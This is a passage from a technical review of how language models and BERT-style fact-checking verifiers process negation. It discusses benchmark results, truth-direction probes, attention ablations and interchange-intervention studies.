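| GPT-5.4-mini | 67.1 | 71.0 | 88.7 | 23.9 | −34 | 30 |
| Gemma 4, 31B | 97.7 | 76.1 | 98.0 | 37.2 | −20 | 41 |

Opus 4.7 and Gemma 4 resemble the hypothetical model that labels every negated claim false. They do fairly well except on negated questions whose correct answer is "yes". Sonnet 4.6 leans slightly toward labeling negated claims true.

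The losses probably overstate the models' difficulty with negation, because some of the negated questions are ambiguous. "Does it not follow that ...?" often invites agreement, so a person who thinks the conclusion follows would naturally answer "yes", which the benchmark marks as wrong. Hasan and colleagues tested this by comparing "incorrect" and "invalid" with "not correct" and "not valid" in otherwise identical questions. Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell from 78.5 to 17.5 per cent and Opus 4.7's from 78.1 to 20.8. Scores that far below 50 per cent suggest that the models consistently read the question the other way. A statement to be judged true or false, such as "McCain does not oppose repeal of the death tax", doesn't have this ambiguity.

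Models also still make errors that look more like ignoring "not". In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked models open questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and then "What is not the capital of Spain?". When the models had answered the first question correctly, GPT-5.6 Luna repeated that answer to the negated question 52.0 per cent of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 39.7 per cent of the time. Within the Gemma 3 family, the rate fell from 60.9 per cent with 4 billion parameters to 37.4 per cent with 27 billion.

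People rarely ask what is *not* a country's capital, so a model might treat the "not" as a mistake. The repetition rate would then be a poor guide to how often the same model would miss a negation in a claim. But Yoon and colleagues also found that the open models repeated an answer more often when they had been more confident in it. If the same holds for verdicts, negated versions of well-known facts could be harder for a model to judge than negated versions of obscure ones. The repeated answers also don't prove that a model missed the "not". In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that open models that often answer negated questions wrongly still contain components that process negation correctly.

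## Where negation is found inside the models

When a model gives the wrong verdict on a negated claim, its output doesn't show whether it lost the "not" or processed the word but based its verdict on something else. Researchers try to tell these apart by examining the vectors inside the network. Most of this work is on generative language models, with fewer studies on encoders such as BERT.

### Probes that fail on negated statements

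A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of a text from a network's internal vectors, or activations. To build a probe for truth, researchers run true and false statements through a language model, record the vector at the end of each statement in a chosen layer, and train the probe to predict from these vectors whether each statement is true. They use the vector at the end because generative models pass information only from earlier words to later ones, so no earlier vector can reflect the whole statement. Training the probe doesn't change the language model, and the probe never receives the text.

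Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, trained such probes on affirmative statements, using a 33-billion-parameter version of LLaMA. The probes were 81 to 83 per cent accurate on scientific facts, a topic left out of the training. They were 37 to 41 per cent accurate on negated facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", which is below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. A probe that ignored "not" would have scored about 18 per cent, so these probes did respond to the word, but too weakly.

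Training the probes on 550 negated statements about companies, as well as the affirmative facts, raised their accuracy on negated facts to between 53 and 60 per cent. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the probes had learned a feature that merely correlates with truth. However, this second test was hard because the training set included the affirmative version of every negated test statement, with the opposite label. Anything a probe memorised about a particular fact would therefore push it towards the wrong answer.

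### A direction for truth and one that reverses

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, suggest that the correlated feature might be close association between the things a statement names. Paris and France are closely associated, which goes with truth in "Paris is in France" and with falsehood in "Paris is not in France". The correlation between a text's probability and its truth reverses in a similar way. For Llama 2 70B, the correlation between log-probability and truth was 0.85 among affirmative statements about cities and −0.63 among the negated statements.

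Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, express the idea as an equation. They approximate the activation vector of a statement as

a = μ + τ t_G + τp t_P

Here μ is the average vector for the topic, τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector t_G is a general truth direction, which points from false to true for both affirmative and negated statements. The direction of t_P depends on polarity: true statements lie further along it than false ones if they are affirmative, but false statements lie further along it if they contain a negation.

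The product τp equals 1 exactly when the sentence would be true with any "not" deleted. A classifier that used only t_P would therefore give a claim and its negation the same verdict, as would a verifier that ignores negation.

In affirmative statements p is always 1, so a probe trained only on them cannot separate the two directions and learns their sum. Suppose that μ is zero, t_G is (1, 0) and t_P is (0, 2). A simple probe, which Marks and Tegmark call a mass-mean probe, uses the direction from the average false statement to the average true one. Ignoring length, this direction is (1, 2) if the probe is trained on the two affirmative statements in the table, and (1, 0) if it is trained on all four, because the t_P parts cancel. The probe scores a statement by taking the dot product of the statement's position with this direction, and classifies it as true if the score is positive.

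| Statement | τ | p | Position | Score, trained on affirmatives | Score, trained on all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | 1 | 1 | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| Paris is in Spain. | −1 | 1 | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Spain. | 1 | −1 | (1, −2) | −3 | 1 |
| Paris is not in France. | −1 | −1 | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 |

The affirmative-trained probe gets both negated statements wrong. If t_G and t_P are at right angles, it gives a true negated statement a score of |t_G|² − |t_P|². It therefore labels negated statements backwards when t_P is longer, guesses when the two are equally long, and labels them correctly when t_G is longer.

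Bürger and colleagues estimated both directions in layer 12 of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. They scored each direction by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. A value of 0.5 is chance, and 0 means that every false statement scores higher than every true one. The AUROC along t_G was 0.98 for affirmative and negated statements together, while t_P gave values close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones. They found a similar pair of directions in Gemma, Mistral and Llama 2 models.

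The paper's classifier, built on t_G, was 93.9 per cent accurate on new topics, but ordinary logistic regression trained on the same mixture of affirmative and negated statements reached 94.6 per cent. So for simple statements, including negations in the training data was enough for logistic regression to do as well.

### The model, the probe or the layer

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, dispute that the probes are to blame. In eight Llama models, they trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements about each of six topics and tested them on the negated versions, counting an AUROC above 0.5 as success. The probes failed on all six topics in both versions of Llama 2 7B. They succeeded on four in Llama 2 13B and Llama 3.1 8B, five in Llama 3.1 70B, and all six in the instruction-trained version of that model. In the more capable models, the kind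 of probe made almost no difference.

Their control experiment supports the view that the truth direction belongs to the language model. When they replaced the trained weights of Llama 3.1 8B with random ones, probes trained and tested on statements about animals had an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the trained model. But 0.5 is a low threshold for success on negated statements, and they examined only one layer of each model.

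How well a probe handles negation depends heavily on which layer it reads. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at all 32 layers of the instruction-trained Llama 3.1 8B. From layer 4, probes trained on affirmative statements about cities were almost perfect on other statements of that kind. In layers 4 to 10, however, they ranked false negated statements above true ones almost every time (AUROC near 0). By the middle layers, they worked on both affirmative and negated statements.

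The strengths of the two directions explain the change. At layer 7, t_P accounted for about 38 per cent of the variation related to truth and t_G for about 10 per cent. This nearly four-to-one ratio is roughly the same as in the worked example, where t_P is twice as long as t_G. At layer 12, each accounted for about 33 per cent, and after that t_P faded while t_G grew stronger. Marks and Tegmark had noticed a similar sequence in Llama 2 13B. In early layers, the direction separating true from false statements was opposite for affirmative and negated statements. These opposing directions then became perpendicular and finally aligned in later layers.

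Bao and colleagues also probed Llama 3.1 8B at layer 12. A probe there would be close to guessing on negated statements, so small differences could decide which topics counted as successes. Their comparison may reflect how early each model develops a general truth direction, as well as whether it has one. But depth can't explain the failures that Levinstein and Herrmann found, because they used the last layer and two others near it. They tested an older model, which fits Bao and colleagues' explanation better.

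A truth direction also depends on the prompt. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before simple factual statements, the direction was nearly perpendicular to the one they found without the question. A verifier receives evidence and usually instructions along with the claim, so a direction learned from statements alone may not apply to it.

A probe can be accurate even if the model doesn't use the direction it finds. To test whether Llama 2 13B uses it, Marks and Tegmark added the direction to the model's activations while it judged false statements about Spanish words. They then measured how far its answers moved towards those it normally gave for true statements. The answers moved 77 per cent of the way when the direction came from a mass-mean probe trained on affirmative statements about cities, and 85 per cent when the training also included negated statements. The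 direction therefore influences the model's answers, at least for affirmative statements, the only kind tested.

### Negation outweighed in later layers

Zhou and colleagues studied how models process "not" by having them complete prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". Six open models scored the right word above the wrong one in only 45 to 58 per cent of the negated prompts, but inserting the negation shifted the scores towards the right word in 95 to 98 per cent of cases. If a model's score for "frog" exceeds its score for "dog" by 5 without the negation and by 2 with it, the negation has shifted the scores in the right direction, but the model still gives the wrong answer.

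To find what was outweighing the negation, Zhou and colleagues disabled attention at the last word of the prompt from a chosen layer onwards, so that the word could attend only to itself and an uninformative first token. With the best choice of layer, accuracy on negated prompts rose to between 64 and 69 per cent. Mistral 7B improved most, from 45.2 to 65.9 per cent. Attention in the later layers evidently brings in words associated with the concept whether or not it is negated. But they chose the best layer using the same prompts, which inflates the result, and about a third of the answers were still wrong.

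In Llama 3.1 8B, disabling attention in small groups of layers sharply reduced accuracy around layer 14 and increased it around layer 17. By layer 4, the vector for the negated concept already indicated whether "not" came before it. The attention around layer 14 then carried forward a representation of the opposite or remaining possibilities. For "not a gas", it favoured "solid". In over 80 per cent of examples, an automated judge found words related to the negated phrase among those that attention promoted. In over 30 per cent, it found that attention suppressed words related to the original concept.

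Yoon and colleagues traced a related process in questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?". In Gemma 3 12B, information from "not" passed first to the words that specify the kind of answer, such as "the capital of", and later to the end of the prompt, where it shifted the activations in a similar direction for different questions. Subtracting that direction restored the original answer in up to 48.6 per cent of cases.

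The shift made some attention heads, the separate units that carry out attention within a layer, retrieve less information from "Spain". It also made other heads draw more on the kind of answer required, and some neurons promote a default alternative such as "Paris". The model doesn't reliably use the stored fact that Madrid is the capital to exclude the original answer, so it can fail when retrieval from "Spain" isn't reduced enough or when its default is that same answer. In one head, the share of attention on words like "Spain" fell from 36.3 to 8.6 per cent when the model succeeded, but only from 38.1 to 17.2 per cent when it repeated the original answer.

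Yoon and colleagues then tried strengthening these effects in the failed cases. Removing what the selected heads retrieved from words like "Spain" changed only about 5 per cent of the answers, while doubling the negation's effect on the selected neurons changed 41 per cent, so late attention does not fully explain these failures. They also trained the model to shift its preference further when it was more confident of the original answer. It then changed its answer on 85.0 per cent of the negated questions from five benchmarks outside the training data, up from 46.9, and its accuracy on the original questions stayed about the same.

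Both studies found models that process "not" but give it too little weight. But their tasks require the model to produce a different word, while a verifier has to compare a claim with its evidence.

### Same event and same polarity

Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026), in *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, examined a task much closer to claim checking. They gave a language model one or three short statements, treated as given, and asked whether a claim must be true, must be false or could not be determined. They propose that the model separates two questions, namely whether a statement and the claim describe the same event, and whether their polarities agree:

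r = m · p_e · p_c

Here m is 1 if the subject, verb and object all match and 0 otherwise. The polarities of the evidence and the claim, p_e and p_c, are 1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. The verdict is true if r is 1, false if it is −1, and undetermined if it is 0.

| Evidence | Claim | m | p_e | p_c | r | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John visited Rome. | John visited Rome. | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | True |
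| John visited Rome. | John did not visit Rome. | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | False |
| John did not visit Rome. | John did not visit Rome. | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | True |
| John did not visit Rome. | John visited Oslo. | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 | Undetermined |

The rule compactly describes how verifiers fail. A verifier that ignores "not" in the claim behaves as if p_c were always 1, while one that has learned FEVER's shortcut uses p_c alone, without the evidence.

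Of seven open models, three were more than 85 per cent accurate on all of Doan and colleagues' behavioural tests. They analysed two of these, Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 Mini, using an interchange intervention. This means running the model on a base prompt and a source prompt, copying part of the activation from the source into the base run, and checking whether the verdict changes as the rule predicts. To copy only one variable, they learned a 64-dimensional subspace for each:

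h′ = h_base + BBᵀ(h_source − h_base)

The columns of B are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the subspace, so multiplying the difference by BBᵀ keeps only the part that lies within the subspace. Training adjusts B but not the language model. If the base prompt is the first row of the table and the source is the second, copying the relative polarity, p_e · p_c, should change the verdict from true to false, even though the base prompt contains no "not".

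The results below are the percentage of predicted verdicts on new events. Doan and colleagues ran several controls for each variable, and the table gives the lowest score among them.

| Variable copied | Phi-4 Mini, end of claim | Phi-4 Mini, before answer | Qwen3-8B, end of claim | Qwen3-8B, before answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polarity of claim | 77.0 | 52.4 | 88.1 | 13.3 |
| Polarity of evidence | 68.3 | 41.7 | 70.2 | 15.3 |
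| Relative polarity | 99.8 | 99.4 | 99.9 | 99.3 |
| Same event | 88.4 | 68.9 | 90.7 | 62.9 |

The separate polarities are clearest near the end of the claim. Just before the answer, they are hard to isolate, but the relative polarity remains. This is consistent with the models having combined the two separate polarities by then.

In another test, the researchers started from a prompt whose events didn't match, so the correct answer was "undetermined". They copied in a "same event" signal from one source and a relative polarity signal from another. Copying both produced the intended true or false verdict in 92 to 99 per cent of cases in Qwen3-8B and 63 to 92 per cent in Phi-4 Mini. Copying only one produced it in at most 12.5 per cent of cases.

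These results don't establish that the models literally multiply these variables. First, when the events match, the relative polarity is the same as the true or false verdict, so the subspace may just contain the model's decision. Second, when the source prompt's events didn't match but the base prompt's did, copying the subspace reversed the verdict almost every time, even when both prompts had the same relative polarity and the verdict should not have changed.

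The subspaces were learned only from "did not", but they also worked with "never", "failed to" and "it is not the case that". They transferred fairly well to 620 examples from the inference dataset MNLI, arranged in groups of four that each covered every combination of polarities. In these examples, copying the opposite relative polarity reversed the models' preference between true and false in 85 to 91 per cent of cases. Qwen3-8B judged all four examples correctly in 54.8 per cent of the groups, and Phi-4 Mini did so in 18.1 per cent.

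Real claims make the matching step much harder. If the evidence is that no one visited Rome, the claim that John visited it is false, but the rule returns "undetermined" because the subjects differ. It would return the same verdict for "Magic Johnson did not play for the Lakers" when the evidence is that the Giants were his only team. The McCain claim also needs a looser match, between opposing repeal and voting against it. A verifier could therefore compare polarities perfectly and still give the wrong verdict because it failed to match the claim with evidence about the same event.

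### Interventions on BERT

Swapping activations to test for negation goes back to work on encoders. Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) built the MoNLI dataset in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*. Each example replaces a word with a more general or more specific one, and "not" reverses which sentence implies the other. Tan and Blanco later used the negated half, NMoNLI, to test RoBERTa.

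They trained four networks on SNLI, then trained them further on some of the negated examples and tested them on negated examples with different words. The table shows accuracy in per cent. CBOW is a simple network that ignores word order, and BiLSTM reads the text in both directions.

| Network | Without "not" | With "not" | With "not", after further training | SNLI, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
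| CBOW | 64.6 | 22.9 | 95.5 | 78.9 → 65.9 |
| BiLSTM | 73.2 | 37.9 | 93.5 | 81.6 → 74.6 |
| ESIM | 86.6 | 39.4 | 96.2 | 87.9 → 56.9 |
| BERT | 94.4 | 2.2 | 90.0 | 90.8 → 90.5 |

Before further training, BERT treated negated examples almost exactly as if "not" were absent. Only 38 SNLI training examples have a negation in both sentences. Adding MNLI, which has about 18,000 such examples, made almost no difference, perhaps because few of them depend on this kind of reasoning.

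All four architectures failed on the negated examples at first but later learned them. Every example in the final test contains "not", however, so a network could pass by reversing all its answers. ESIM's score on SNLI fell sharply, which suggests that it may have done something like this. BERT kept its score on ordinary examples, which is better evidence that it learned to reverse the implication only when "not" is present.

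Geiger and colleagues looked for this procedure inside the retrained BERT. If BERT first computes which of the two words is more general and then reverses the answer when there is a "not", one of its vectors should store the relation between the words. They chose the third-layer vector for the replaced word in the second sentence and swapped it between every pair of MoNLI examples, about seven million swaps. They found groups of 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples within which every swap had the predicted effect. Even groups of 20 would be extremely unlikely to arise by chance. But the largest group contains under 4 per cent of the 2,678 examples, so the experiment supports this account for only part of what BERT does. BERT may store the relation elsewhere for other examples, or in only part of the vector.

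### What this implies for RoBERTa and graph encoders

RoBERTa's vectors may still encode the "not" even when its verdict on a flipped Snopes or PolitiFact claim doesn't change. These experiments show that generative models can process the word and still answer from an association, and Cao's reweighted sentence vectors suggest that encoders can do the same. A verifier's final classifier also resembles a probe. If it learns from claims that are nearly all affirmative, nothing in its training distinguishes truth from a feature that reverses under negation.

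The comparison between verifiers and probes has limits. Training a verifier changes the encoder as well as the classifier, so it could strengthen or remove a truth direction, whereas training a probe leaves the model unchanged. BERT and RoBERTa let every word attend to the words on both sides, so there is no reason to expect information about negation to move between words as it does in Llama or Gemma. BERT and RoBERTa are also far smaller than the models in the probing studies, and Bao and colleagues found the least consistent truth directions in the smallest model they tested.

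The results are even weaker evidence about graph encoders. GET starts from fixed word vectors and updates the claim's words once, so it lacks the many layers over which a general truth direction could gradually replace one that reverses under negation. The results are more likely to apply to KGAT, because a BERT encoder processes the claim and the evidence together before the graph steps.

Similar experiments could be run on verifiers. One could freeze Wu and colleagues' original RoBERTa verifier and train a new classifier on its summary vectors, using both original and flipped claims. If the new classifier judged unseen pairs correctly, the encoder had kept the information needed for the verdict and the old classifier had failed to use it. In GET, one could give the flipped claim's vector only to the attention step or only to the final classifier, and see which substitution changes the verdict.

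Another option is to copy a learned subspace. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) applied this method to a BERT model trained on MoNLI, looking in the classification token's vector for one variable that records negation and another that records the relation between the words. In a verifier, the corresponding variables would be the claim's polarity and whether the evidence describes the same event as the claim.
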